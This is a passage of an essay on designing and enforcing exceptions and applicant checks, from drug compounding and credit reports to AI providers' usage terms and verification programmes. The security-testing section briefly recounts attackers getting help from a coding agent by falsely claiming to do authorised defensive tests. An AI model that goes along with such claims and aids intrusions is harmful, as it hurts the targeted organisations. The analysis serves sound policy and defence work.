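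The companies that stayed in the business needed a reason why their products were not copies. National Law Review's *Not Joking Around* (2026) reports that many compounders added a second ingredient, most often vitamin B12, and argued that the mixture was a different drug. Telehealth companies also offered "personalised" doses in strengths that the manufacturers did not sell. Some patients do need an unusual dose, perhaps because the standard one makes them sick. But a company can also put the same vitamin in every vial and the same sentence on every prescription, so that the "individual" change costs almost nothing. Pitts (2026), in *The Vitamin Alibi*, mocks the idea that a vitamin can turn a knockoff into personalised medicine.

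### The FDA's response in 2026

On 6 February 2026 the FDA announced that it would act against compounded GLP-1 drugs, including by restricting the active ingredients used in mass-marketed versions. Two weeks later it sent warning letters to 30 telehealth companies. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that the letters concerned false or misleading claims about the drugs. The FDA can police advertising more easily than compounding because it can read a website without inspecting prescriptions, but a company can correct its website and keep selling the same drugs.

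The FDA's statement of 1 April addressed the copying itself, explaining that a mixture such as semaglutide with B12 could still be essentially a copy because both ingredients are already on the market. The test is whether the patient takes the mixture by the same route as the commercial products and whether the amount of each ingredient is similar, for instance within 10 percent. The FDA also quantified "regularly or in inordinate amounts", saying that it does not intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions a month for a particular copy.

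A limit of four prescriptions a month lets a pharmacy serve a few unusual patients but is too low for a mass-market business. Supplying a million patients with one prescription each a month would take 250,000 pharmacies, far more than the country has. National Law Review traces the limit to guidance from 2018, so it already existed when the shortages ended, yet it did not stop the trade. A company that claims its product is different from the commercial drug is also claiming that the limit on copies does not apply.

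A pharmacy could get around the 10 percent figure by choosing a dose 15 percent stronger than the nearest commercial one. The words "easily substitutable" are meant to prevent this, but they are vague enough that compounders may dispute their meaning. Foley notes that the April statement does not have the force of law, and that the FDA has not explained what kind of documentation, or how much, a prescriber must keep.

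On 30 April the FDA proposed to exclude semaglutide, tirzepatide and an older drug, liraglutide, from the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use in bulk. The FDA had reviewed nominations for all three and did not find enough evidence to include them. National Law Review reports that, in the FDA's view, the nominations did not show that the approved products were medically unsuitable for certain patients. Semaglutide and tirzepatide were already off both the bulk list and the shortage list, so the proposal mainly closes a way that facilities might have resumed compounding the two drugs. It does not change the rules for pharmacies under section 503A. Comments closed on 29 June, and in July NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, reported that the FDA was still reviewing them and had not made a final decision.

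The FDA action most useful to anyone who writes exceptions is its 18 September warning letter to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports the central accusation, that the company had copied the drugs in "inordinate amounts". A Taiwanese news summary, *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), gives more of the FDA's reasoning. Inspectors found prescriptions with no finding that the compounded product made a significant difference for the individual patient, and large numbers that repeated the same finding. The FDA did not accept that adding B12 or niacinamide, another B vitamin, made a product significantly different. It treated the volume that Empower produced and shipped as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext.

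The letter also criticised the telehealth platforms that send Empower its prescriptions. Their preset menus could steer prescribers to a product that somebody else had already chosen. Contracts required prescribers to use their own judgement, but the FDA's position was that such a term does not fix the problem if the workflow leads them to a predetermined choice.

A warning letter is only an accusation, and no court has ruled on this one. It also took ten months to arrive after the inspection that prompted it. The FDA (2017) had already told Empower in an earlier letter that some of its products did not meet the conditions of section 503A. JD Supra's *A “New Era” of Consumer Medicine?* questions whether current law can achieve what the FDA wants, and expects little help from Congress. In October 2026, *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels,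 2026) still described a growing trade.

### The compounders' case

Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* that supporters of compounding say it improves access, lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual version of a drug. The price argument has merit. Semuels interviewed a 72-year-old woman with prediabetes and high blood pressure who paid \$250 a month for compounded tirzepatide, compared with \$399 on the manufacturer's website. Patients like her would lose that saving if the trade closed. But the saving is much smaller than it was during the shortage, and section 503A does not make an exception for cost. Concern about cost is a good argument for changing the price or the law, but a weaker one for calling each patient a special case.

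The argument from prescribers' judgement is harder to answer. Congress left it to the prescriber to decide whether a change makes a significant difference, and a pharmacist is badly placed to overrule a doctor who has seen the patient. The FDA has not specified the paperwork, so a pharmacy that holds a signed statement can say that it did what the law requires. Saremi (2026), in *I'm an obesity expert and can't wait for the compounding craze to stop*, replies that a prescriber who cannot name the medical reason does not have one. This seems right, and naming the reason takes little effort for a prescriber who has thought about the patient. The woman in Semuels's article had first asked her own doctor, who refused because he thought the side effects outweighed the benefits. A telehealth site then prescribed the drug after a brief questionnaire. Her doctor may have been too cautious, but the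 questionnaire is unlikely to have involved more judgement than he used.

The government has not been entirely consistent. In October 2026, while the FDA was pursuing GLP-1 compounders, its parent department, HHS, announced that it would not act against pharmacies that compound six peptides (short chains of amino acids). NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026) lists them as BPC-157, epitalon, KPV, MOTS-c, semax and TB-500. HHS's notice, *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), cites the lack of approved alternatives and "significant interest" in the substances. The policy is meant to last while the FDA decides which peptides to allow permanently, but it has no end date. HHS may reconsider if a safety problem appears, but by then pharmacies may have another large group of customers whose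 access they can defend.

### Firm offers and trigger leads

Credit bureaus have had a similar exception for decades. They generally may not sell reports for marketing, but a lender may get information about people who have never contacted it if it makes each of them a "firm offer of credit". Lenders call this prescreening. The lender gives the bureau its criteria, such as a minimum credit score, and the bureau supplies the names and addresses of people who match. The lender must then honour its offer to anyone who still meets the criteria. In effect, consumers trade some privacy for a real offer, and they can opt out.

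A lender that makes a firm offer may still check that the person qualifies, apply other criteria that it set in advance, and require collateral. A business that only wants the list can therefore make an offer worth very little. In *Cole v. U.S. Capital* (2004), a federal appeals court considered a mailing that advertised up to \$19,500 of credit for buying a car but guaranteed only \$300. The court held that judges should look at all the terms of an offer to decide whether it has real value to the consumer or is advertising in disguise. The FDA's argument about Empower is much the same, because in both cases the licensee has the right document and the question is whether that document has any substance.

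Bureaus later found a more profitable use for the exception. When someone applies for a mortgage, the lender requests their credit report from a bureau, and the bureau learns that the applicant is seeking a mortgage. Bureaus sold that fact to competing lenders, often within a day, as a "trigger lead". Applicants could then get dozens of calls and texts from companies they had never heard of, and some callers let them believe they were dealing with their original lender. The sale was legal if the buyer made a firm offer. Defenders of trigger leads said they helped borrowers compare prices. This must be true for some borrowers, since even a slightly lower rate can save thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. But applicants had not asked for the comparison and usually did not know applying would prompt these offers.

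Congress restricted the practice in the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act of 2025, which President Trump signed in September of that year and which took effect in March 2026. A bureau may now sell a mortgage trigger lead only if the buyer makes a firm offer and also meets one of these conditions:

- it certifies to the bureau, with documentation, that the consumer has authorised it to receive the report;
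- it made or services the consumer's current mortgage; or
- it is an insured bank or credit union where the consumer has an account.

This is a better design than tightening the word "firm" again, because a company with no existing relationship with the applicant can write an offer to anybody but cannot easily invent a mortgage or bank account. The consent route is the weakest of the three. A website that compares mortgage rates could collect consent in a line of small print and pass it to many lenders, each of which could then show it to the bureau. Large banks also gain an advantage over small lenders, because so many applicants already have accounts with them. The Act covers only home loans, so leads from other applications, such as those for car loans, stay under the old rule. Nine months is too short to tell whether lenders have moved to the consent route.

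### Four tests for an exception

These cases suggest four things to check in any exception: who certifies that a case qualifies, whether volume is limited, whether the licensee must support its reason with evidence, and when the exception ends. The table applies these checks to the exceptions above and to two common ones in AI usage policies.

| Exception | Who certifies | Limit on volume | Evidence of the reason | End |
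|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a drug in shortage | The FDA | None | The FDA's finding on supply | When the shortage ends |
| Changing a drug for one patient | The prescriber | None | A documented difference, in no set form | None |
| Compounding the six peptides | The health department, for everyone at once | None | None beyond a prescription | No date |
| Trigger leads before March 2026 | The buyer | None | A firm offer | None |
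| Trigger leads since March 2026 | The buyer | None | Consent, or an existing loan or account | None |
| AI decisions with human review | The deployer | None | None as a matter of routine | None |
| AI for authorised security testing | The tester | None | The system owner's permission | None in most published terms |

Whoever certifies that an exception applies should not earn money from that decision. The shortage exception met this standard, because the FDA decided when it applied and compounders could challenge the decision only in court. A prescriber who works through a telehealth platform is less independent, because the platform makes money when patients get the drug.

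A limit on volume works only if it covers everyone who relies on the exception. The FDA's limit of four prescriptions a month applies to copies, so claiming that a product is different avoids both the ban and the limit. A licensor could instead use a number as the threshold for inspecting records. An honest specialist with many unusual patients could then carry on after an inspection, while a company that gave the same reason for all its customers would have trouble justifying it.

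Evidence for an exception should be specific to the case. Empower's prescriptions apparently contained reasons, but the same reason appeared repeatedly. Comparing records across many customers is therefore more useful than checking whether each file is complete, and the comparison is easy to automate.

An exception also needs an end date, but one is not always enough. The shortage exception ended on schedule, and within months the companies had moved their customers to another exception. A licensor that closes an exception should check where the activity moves next.

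### Human review in AI terms

Several AI companies let customers automate important decisions if a person checks them. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, require human review of automated high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance and medicine. Anthropic's review requirement also covers more than medical recommendations.

On the four tests, this exception looks weak. The deployer decides whether it has a reviewer, and it does not normally have to send the provider any proof. The published terms set no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. Suppose a company uses a model to reject job applicants and employs one person to click "confirm" on a thousand rejections in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than 29 seconds for each applicant. The company can say that a human reviewed every decision,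 much as a telehealth company can say that a doctor signed every prescription. The company is in breach if nobody looks at the decisions, but employing someone who looks and always agrees exploits a gap in the terms.

There is good evidence that this kind of review happens, though the best-known case does not involve an AI company's terms. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payments to doctors and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. If a language model had also written a persuasive explanation for each rejection, reviewers would probably have been less likely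 to disagree.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. Reviewers tend to defer to the system or override it in the wrong cases. This is a more serious objection than laziness, because even a conscientious deployer who hired careful reviewers could get little protection from them.

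European law has already dealt with a credit bureau that relied on someone else's review. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose the protection whenever one company calculated the score and another announced the result. Under this ruling, having a reviewer matters less than how much the reviewer actually influences the decision.

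An AI company could write its own exception in the same way, requiring that reviewers see the underlying material as well as the model's recommendation, have authority to change the result, and handle no more cases than they can read. At five minutes a case, one person can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so a deployer making 10,000 decisions a day could not meet this requirement with two reviewers. The company could check this without reading any applicant's file, since it already knows roughly how many requests each deployer sends.

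The rate at which reviewers overrule the model is an ambiguous measure of whether they check its output, because a rate near zero may mean that nobody is reading or that the model is usually right. Deployers could get a clearer answer by occasionally inserting a case with an obvious error and recording whether the reviewer catches it. This takes some staff time, and small companies will dislike it. The test seems reasonable for decisions about jobs, homes and medical treatment, but excessive for a tool that drafts letters for an adviser who rewrites them anyway.

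There is so far no public case of an AI company acting against a deployer for sham human review. AI companies publish little about enforcement, so this is only weak evidence that sham review is rare. The risk that deployers will misuse the exception in AI companies' terms is inferred from cases like Cigna's.

### Security testing

Misuse of the exception for security testing is better documented. Providers allow testing that a system's owner has authorised because defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group had told the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive tests.

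This was a breach, since no owner had authorised anything. It succeeded because the person who wanted the exception was the only one certifying it, a problem that also matters for gaps. Some providers now vet security researchers before loosening safeguards, but ordinary accounts can still claim to be testing, and a model cannot independently check what a user types.

The testing exception should be easier to limit than human review, because a professional test normally begins with a written agreement that names the systems, the people and the dates. A provider could ask for this agreement before allowing the riskiest work, and end the permission on the last date in it. The provider would not need to cap the number of tests, although it should look more closely at an account whose user claims to be testing dozens of unrelated organisations at once.

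An attacker could still set up a company, authorise a test of its own server and then use the access against someone else. The list of named systems is the best protection against this. If the agreement covers one server and the agent starts to probe a hospital's systems, the provider can tell that the work has gone outside the exception without judging the customer's intentions.

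## Checking applicants and their stated purposes

A licensor usually learns why an applicant wants a product by asking. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a business that wants consumer reports must identify itself, certify its purposes and promise not to use the reports for anything else. The agency selling the reports must make reasonable efforts to verify the buyer's identity and the uses it has certified. It may not sell the reports if it has reasonable grounds to believe the buyer has a forbidden purpose.

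An unchecked certification still has some value. Honest applicants learn the limits from it, and customers who have signed one will find it harder to claim later that they misunderstood. Lying to obtain a consumer report is also a federal crime. But honest and dishonest applicants sign the same form, so the signature does not help the licensor tell them apart.

An applicant's identity is easier to check than its purpose. A real company leaves traces in public registers, at its address and with its bank. A purpose is only a plan, and an applicant who describes it truthfully may later change it. Checks on new applicants therefore work best against sham businesses. Even so, in the best-documented American case, the data broker ChoicePoint failed to detect them.

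### ChoicePoint's false subscribers

ChoicePoint sold personal data to more than 50,000 subscribers, including insurers, banks, landlords, debt collectors and private investigators. Applicants had to send documents showing they were legitimate businesses with a lawful purpose, and ChoicePoint assured consumers that every customer went through "a rigorous credentialing process". The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) alleges that people passed this process with false credentials, and describes what the company accepted from them.

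Some of the documents applicants gave ChoicePoint cast doubt on the businesses they were supposed to prove. They included an overdue utility bill, a telephone bill at the residential rate, and articles of incorporation for a suspended or inactive company. One tax registration had been cancelled a few days before the application. Applicants gave one business address on their tax documents and another on their utility statements, or used an apartment or a rented mailbox as their office. Some left out their business licence number or even their last name. ChoicePoint also approved people whom its own reports linked to possible fraud using someone else's Social Security number.

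Many of these oddities can be innocent, since a new business may pay a bill late or use a home telephone. Suppose that 50,000 businesses apply, that 50 of them are frauds, and that a check flags 90 percent of the frauds and 5 percent of the honest businesses. It flags 45 frauds and about 2,500 honest businesses, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged applicants are frauds. Staff who find that nearly every flag is a false alarm will be tempted to ignore them all. But if a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, applying it to the flagged group leaves about 40 frauds and 125 honest businesses. Roughly one in four of these is a fraud, and the company can afford to visit all 165 offices. The figures are invented, but they suggest that ChoicePoint's main mistake was failing to inquire further after a warning sign, rather than accepting any particular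 document.

Another sign was that supposedly separate businesses sent ChoicePoint applications from the same fax numbers, and some used fax machines in public commercial premises. ChoicePoint would have found the shared numbers only by comparing applications, because a clerk reading one form at a time would have seen nothing strange about the number.

ChoicePoint also had the information to test at least one subscriber's stated purpose. The subscriber claimed to lease apartments and had said on its application how many units it had. Over a fairly short period, it bought far more consumer reports than it had units, and ChoicePoint kept supplying them without checking why. Landlords screen several people for each vacancy, but only some of their apartments become vacant in any year. If 40 apartments in a building of 100 became vacant and each attracted three applicants, the landlord would need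 120 reports for the whole year. The complaint does not give the subscriber's actual numbers.

Another subscriber had a disconnected telephone and a wrong address, and paid only with money orders from several issuers, but ChoicePoint continued to sell to it. Since 2001, law enforcement agencies had been sending the company subpoenas that alerted it to fraudulent accounts.

In February 2005, as California law required, ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that it might have disclosed their data to people with no lawful purpose. It later notified 111,000 people in other states and then another 17,000, for a total of 163,000. The buyers had obtained Social Security numbers, dates of birth and nearly 10,000 credit reports, and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed. Without California's law, the public might have learned of this much later.

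ChoicePoint settled in 2006 without admitting a violation. It agreed to pay \$10 million in civil penalties, which the FTC described as the largest in its history, and \$5 million in redress for consumers. The settlement also required it to verify the identity of businesses that applied for consumer reports, visit some of their premises and audit how subscribers used the reports. There seems to be no public count of how many false applicants these measures stopped. The FTC obtained another order against the company in 2009 over a later breach.

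The \$15 million settlement comes to \$300 for each of the 50,000 subscribers. If a proper check cost more than that, a company that cared only about money would have done better to skip the checks and pay the settlement, especially since it might never have been caught. Calling an applicant and comparing two addresses costs much less than \$300, but visiting every applicant's office might not.

### A false private investigator

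Hieu Minh Ngo, a Vietnamese man, ran websites that sold identity thieves the personal data they needed to impersonate Americans. The cybersecurity news site Krebs on Security (2015) reports that he obtained some of it through Court Ventures, a Californian company that collected court records, by posing as a private investigator based in the United States. Court Ventures had a contract with US Info Search, an Ohio company, that let Court Ventures' customers search US Info Search's records on about 200 million people.

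The credit bureau Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012. For almost ten months afterwards, Ngo kept paying for searches by wire transfer from a bank in Singapore, until the Secret Service told Experian what he was doing. He pleaded guilty, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison.

According to the transcript of his plea hearing, obtained by Krebs on Security (2014), more than 1,300 customers paid Ngo at least \$1.9 million between 2007 and February 2013 to look up more than three million Americans, or about 60 cents a person. These totals cover his whole business, which used databases he had hacked as well as data from Court Ventures. The tax authorities later confirmed that criminals had filed false returns worth \$65 million in the names of 13,673 people whose details he had sold, or about \$4,750 per victim.

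Experian disputed much of the coverage. In *The Facts on Court Ventures and Experian*, Tschopp (2014) wrote for the company that nobody had accessed an Experian database, and that reports of 200 million lost records were false because the real number was much lower. He was right about the number, because 200 million is the size of the database that Ngo could search, and Ngo had to pay for each search.

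The records did belong to US Info Search, but that is a weaker defence because Experian owned the business that was selling them to Ngo. An Experian executive told a Senate committee that the company had not had "total access" to the information it needed to vet Court Ventures before the purchase. That may explain why Experian missed Ngo in March. By April, though, it owned the customer accounts, and a customer who claimed to be an American investigator but paid from Singapore should have attracted attention. A licensor could reasonably treat the sale of a licensee as a new application and ask the buyer to check the licensee's largest customers again.

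The companies described the permitted use differently. Tschopp wrote that Court Ventures' customers could use the data to find a person's address and so decide which court records to review. The chief executive of US Info Search said the data was for verifying identities and preventing fraud. Someone reviewing Ngo's account would have needed to know which description was correct, because many searches for Social Security numbers would look odd for finding addresses but much less odd for verifying identities and preventing fraud.

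### Applicants with two kinds of purpose

Ngo chose a good cover by posing as a private investigator. An investigator may have a reason to look up almost anyone, so neither the names nor the number of searches will necessarily seem wrong. A landlord, by contrast, has reason to look up only prospective tenants, and the number of apartments limits how many there can be.

Genuine investigators are also hard to screen. An investigator might order a credit report for an employer, with the job applicant's written consent, and the next day take on a client who wants to know about her husband's debts before a divorce. The law permits only the first use. A lawyer may obtain a report to collect a debt for a client, but generally not to find out whether an opponent is worth suing. A security firm may screen guards it plans to hire, then receive a client's request to look into a former employee. All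 of them have real licences and offices and would pass any identity check.

The FTC named attorneys, insurance companies, private investigators, detective agencies and protective service firms as customers who typically have both permitted and prohibited purposes for using reports. It faulted ChoicePoint for not using site visits, audits or other verification to make sure that these customers used reports only for permitted purposes. Audits are probably the most useful of these checks, because an auditor can ask about a particular report. If an investigator says that the subject of the report had applied for a job, there should be a signed consent form.

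A licensor can make audits easier by asking for a purpose with each order instead of once a year. A lawyer helping a client collect on a court judgment might have to enter the judgment's number, which the licensor can look up without reading anything confidential. Some work has no such public record, and customers who order many reports will resent the extra typing. They may also paste in the same reason every time, as prescribers of compounded drugs did, but the licensor can search for repeated reasons.

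AI companies face a similar problem with security researchers and biologists. A researcher who asks a model to find a flaw in software may want to fix the flaw or use it to break into a hospital's computers. Credentials show that an applicant is skilled, but skilled people can also do more damage. The comparison with investigators is an inference, but it helps explain why providers apply their strictest checks to these two fields.

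### Test purchases and test sign-ups

Regulators can test a seller's checks by applying as a customer. In 2013 FTC staff posed as individuals and companies and asked 45 data brokers for consumer information to use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. The law firm Hunton reports that ten of the brokers appeared willing to sell it without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Some offered lists of people for prescreened credit offers, and others offered data for insurance or hiring decisions. The FTC sent the ten brokers warning letters, but these were not formal complaints, and in them the FTC did not decide whether the Act covered the companies.

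Ten of 45 brokers, or 22 percent, is a bad result for such an easy test. The FTC's testers openly stated purposes that the Act covers, so a broker only had to recognise them and either follow the Act or refuse. The other 35 brokers may have done so, but their results are weak evidence of how they would have treated a buyer who falsely said the data was for marketing.

The consumer group PIRG published a comparable test of AI companies in March 2026. It had already found that a teddy bear made by FoloToy and running on an OpenAI model discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to light a match. To find out what a company would have to tell a provider before building such a toy, PIRG's researchers applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that they used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

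Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reports that four of the five companies asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. The fifth, Anthropic, asked how the applicants meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. Once they had access, the researchers used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) identifies the three platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

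The result is most awkward for Google. Its terms forbid developers to use its models in products directed at people under 18, yet a company with "Toy" in its name could sign up and build a talking bear. OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for children if the developer adds suitable safeguards, so they had no reason to reject PIRG just for making a toy. For them, the test showed how little they knew about a new customer, but not how they would have responded if PIRG had released the bear and children had started talking to it.

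Even Anthropic's question was easy to avoid. NBC News found that Anthropic's additional guidelines on products for minors appeared only to developers who signed up as organisations, not to those who chose "individual". A developer could choose "individual" to avoid the guidelines, but an honest hobbyist could just as easily miss them by accident. Nobody has shown that a toymaker deliberately used this gap in the company's intake process.

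PIRG also found sellers advertising more than 20 toys as using OpenAI's models and five as using Google's. These claims are weaker evidence than the sign-up test, because some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or said that one toy used both companies' systems. They may have been using a famous name without using the company's models.

OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it monitors the use of its services with classifiers, programs that look for harmful content. This approach is reasonable because most new developers are harmless, many are students or very small businesses, and a long application would put some of them off. But a single question about whether a product is for children would take seconds to answer. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Landymore that in a provider's place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said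 they were making a product for kids. A provider could keep such a list without refusing anyone and use it to decide which products to examine first.

Retailers have begun to do some of this checking instead. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon now requires brands to get its approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements before selling AI toys. The campaign group Fairplay said Amazon had also removed several makers' toys, but that a few others had "slipped through the cracks" and that it was unclear how the approvals would work. A retailer can inspect the finished toy and the age printed on its box, neither of which exists when a developer opens an account. But a toymaker can avoid Amazon's check by selling from its own website.

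### What AI providers check now

The providers' stricter checks apply to particular models and features. When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in 2025, it asked for a government-issued identity document. Singh (2025) reports that one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so the same person could have verified about four a year. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each individual to a single account or organisation, and warns that people who attempt more may lose access. This rule would have been useful at ChoicePoint, where several fictitious companies shared one fax machine. Someone who wants many accounts can still pay other people to lend their identities, but this adds expense and involves people who could become witnesses.

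OpenAI may also ask a business for its registration number, official documents and information about its activities or intended use. It may compare these with public records and screen the applicant for risk. But an applicant that fails can keep its existing access. Verification is required only for certain products, models and programmes, not for building on OpenAI's models in general.

Cybersecurity has the most developed system. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Its current programme, Daybreak, has two access tiers, Blue and Red, and separate application routes for individuals, enterprises and governments. An employee can begin an enterprise's application,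 but an administrator must approve and submit it, so one employee should not be able to enrol a whole company unnoticed.

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security expertise and the defensive work they want to do. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into something for outside customers, and they should keep the approved workspace for internal security work. Keeping a separate workspace is a sensible way to handle mixed purposes, because unrelated requests stand out. If a firm's marketing chatbot and its security testing shared an account, OpenAI would have to work out which requests belonged to which.

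Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has three tiers of access. Organisations that use its API or enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while independent researchers can get only the Defense access tier. Applicants give details of themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for the programme, excludes organisations with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. This disadvantages privacy-conscious customers, but Anthropic could hardly audit approved users without those records.

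Both programmes still rely partly on certification. For its most permissive cybersecurity models, OpenAI requires individuals to turn on stronger account protection, but SecurityBrief UK reports that organisations may instead attest that their login system resists phishing. A large company's approved account would be very valuable to a thief, so it is odd that the company faces the weaker check. OpenAI may have decided that it cannot easily inspect another company's login system, though it could ask for an outside auditor's report.

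AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked its author's research one morning and that the company approved the author about three hours later. The author guessed that the approval depended on public work connected to a particular organisation, such as published research, conference talks and discoveries of named software flaws. This is only one applicant's experience and guess. If the guess is right, Anthropic is using better evidence than a utility bill, because a record of published research takes years to build. But relying on that record also favours well-known people over capable newcomers and those whose employers do not let them publish.

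Less is public about access for biologists. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a special access programme for life-science research in which the company would consider an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Biology has an advantage over cybersecurity because many universities and companies have a biosafety committee that reviews risky experiments before they begin. A provider could ask for the committee's approval of a named project and limit access to that work. American rules require such committees mainly at institutions that receive federal research money, so a small private laboratory may have none. The provider would then have to assess the work itself or find somebody who can.

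### An intake check for a fictional deployer

The case of the apartment-leasing subscriber suggests a check that an AI provider could run on ordinary business applicants, who will never go through a vetted programme. The provider would ask who the applicant's customers are, estimate how much use they would generate, and compare that estimate with the volume the applicant wants.

Suppose a company called Tern Desk applies for API access. It says it runs an assistant that books appointments for 12 dental practices, and it asks for a limit of 600,000 requests a day. The provider asks two more questions and learns that a typical practice has about 60 conversations with patients a day, each taking about eight requests to the model.

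| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Dental practices | 12 |
| Conversations per practice per day | 60 |
| Model requests per conversation | 8 |
| Expected requests per day | 5,760 |
| Ceiling, allowing twice the customers and days three times as busy | 34,560 |
| Requests per day that Tern Desk wants | 600,000 |

Tern Desk is requesting about 104 times its expected use and 17 times a generous ceiling. It would need about 208 practices to justify the request, even with the same allowances for growth and busy days.

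Tern Desk may have a harmless reason for requesting such a high limit. It may be about to sign a contract with a national chain of dentists, or it may have thought it had nothing to lose by asking. It could also be planning to resell access, collect answers for training its own model, or write thousands of fake reviews. The provider doesn't need to decide which of these is true. It can immediately grant 35,000 requests a day, which is enough for the business Tern Desk has described, and offer to raise the limit when it sees evidence of more customers.

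The provider should get its evidence from a source other than Tern Desk. It could ask for the names of all 12 practices, choose three itself, look up their telephone numbers independently and call to ask whether they use the assistant. If Tern Desk chose the three, it could give the numbers of friends. Three ten-minute calls would take half an hour of staff time, which would be too much for every hobbyist but is reasonable for a customer that wants 600,000 requests a day.

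A dishonest applicant who knows about the check has two obvious ways round it. Tern Desk could claim to have 208 practices, but that is a riskier lie than claiming 12, because a company with so many customers ought to have reviews, job advertisements and links on dentists' websites. Or it could open 18 accounts under different names and ask for a little under 35,000 requests on each, so that every application looked normal on its own. To catch this, the provider would have to compare the applications' payment cards, addresses, devices and wording, much as ChoicePoint should have compared fax numbers.

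Honest companies will sometimes fail the comparison too. An assistant that checks its own work may need 80 requests per conversation instead of eight, and a new company may have no customers. Tern Desk should therefore be able to explain its design and get a higher limit without waiting weeks. None of the providers' published procedures described above includes this calculation, although OpenAI may already ask businesses for their intended use and can count their requests.

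Comparing a customer's volume of requests with their stated purpose doesn't catch misuse that takes few requests. A stalker needs only one address, and someone planning an attack on a hospital might need only a few hundred requests, well within the limit for a single dental practice. When a small amount of use can do serious harm, the provider has to check the purpose itself.

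## Keeping terms in force through resellers

A licensor can check every applicant and still not know who uses its product, because many licensees resell access. The false investigator at Court Ventures, for example, was searching another company's records. Licensors usually deal with resale through flow-down terms, which each reseller must include in its contracts with its own customers, but the licensor may have a contract only with the first company in the chain.

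American mobile carriers relied on such terms when they sold access to their customers' locations. The terms failed, and in April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, fined four carriers almost \$200 million.

### From AT&T to a Missouri sheriff

A mobile phone regularly contacts nearby masts, so its carrier knows roughly where it is even when nobody is making a call. Until March 2019, AT&T sold access to this information for services such as roadside assistance and fraud prevention. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against the company, AT&T sold access to two "aggregators", LocationSmart and Zumigo, which resold it to companies that ran location services, sometimes through a further intermediary. Counting the aggregators, 88 businesses had access. When it first proposed fining AT&T, the FCC (2020) noted that the company had direct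 contracts with only five of the service companies. That left 81 businesses that had no direct contract with AT&T.

One of these was Securus, which provides phone services to prisons and jails. AT&T's data went from LocationSmart to 3Cinteractive, and then to Securus. AT&T had approved Securus's use of locations for a service that handled inmates' collect calls, which the recipient pays for. Securus also ran a service that AT&T had never reviewed, which let police and prison officials find a phone without the owner's knowledge.

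Cory Hutcheson, a sheriff in Missouri, used Securus's system to locate phones. He entered a number, uploaded a document and ticked a box certifying that the document gave him permission. The system immediately sent him the phone's location, whatever he had uploaded. His documents included his health insurance policy, his car insurance policy and pages from training materials for sheriffs. He located hundreds of people this way, including officers of the state highway patrol. At least 147 of his targets between 2014 and 2017 were AT&T customers. He pleaded guilty to federal charges in November 2018 and served time in jail.

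### The use case and the consent record

AT&T's written rules were fairly strict. A service company had to submit a "use case" describing what it wanted locations for and how it would ask phone owners for consent. AT&T reviewed each use case and approved it only for a specific purpose. Federal rules required the owner's express consent before a carrier disclosed a location, and AT&T's contracts passed the job of obtaining it to the service company at the end of the chain. The aggregators had to monitor whether the service companies did this. AT&T could cut off any company it believed was breaking the terms.

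The aggregators also had to send AT&T evidence of the consents every day. According to the FCC, a consent record held an identifier for the phone's owner, the time of the consent and the version of the notice the owner had supposedly seen. AT&T said it checked daily that every request had a record. But it did not verify consent before releasing a location, and relied on the service companies' word that owners had agreed.

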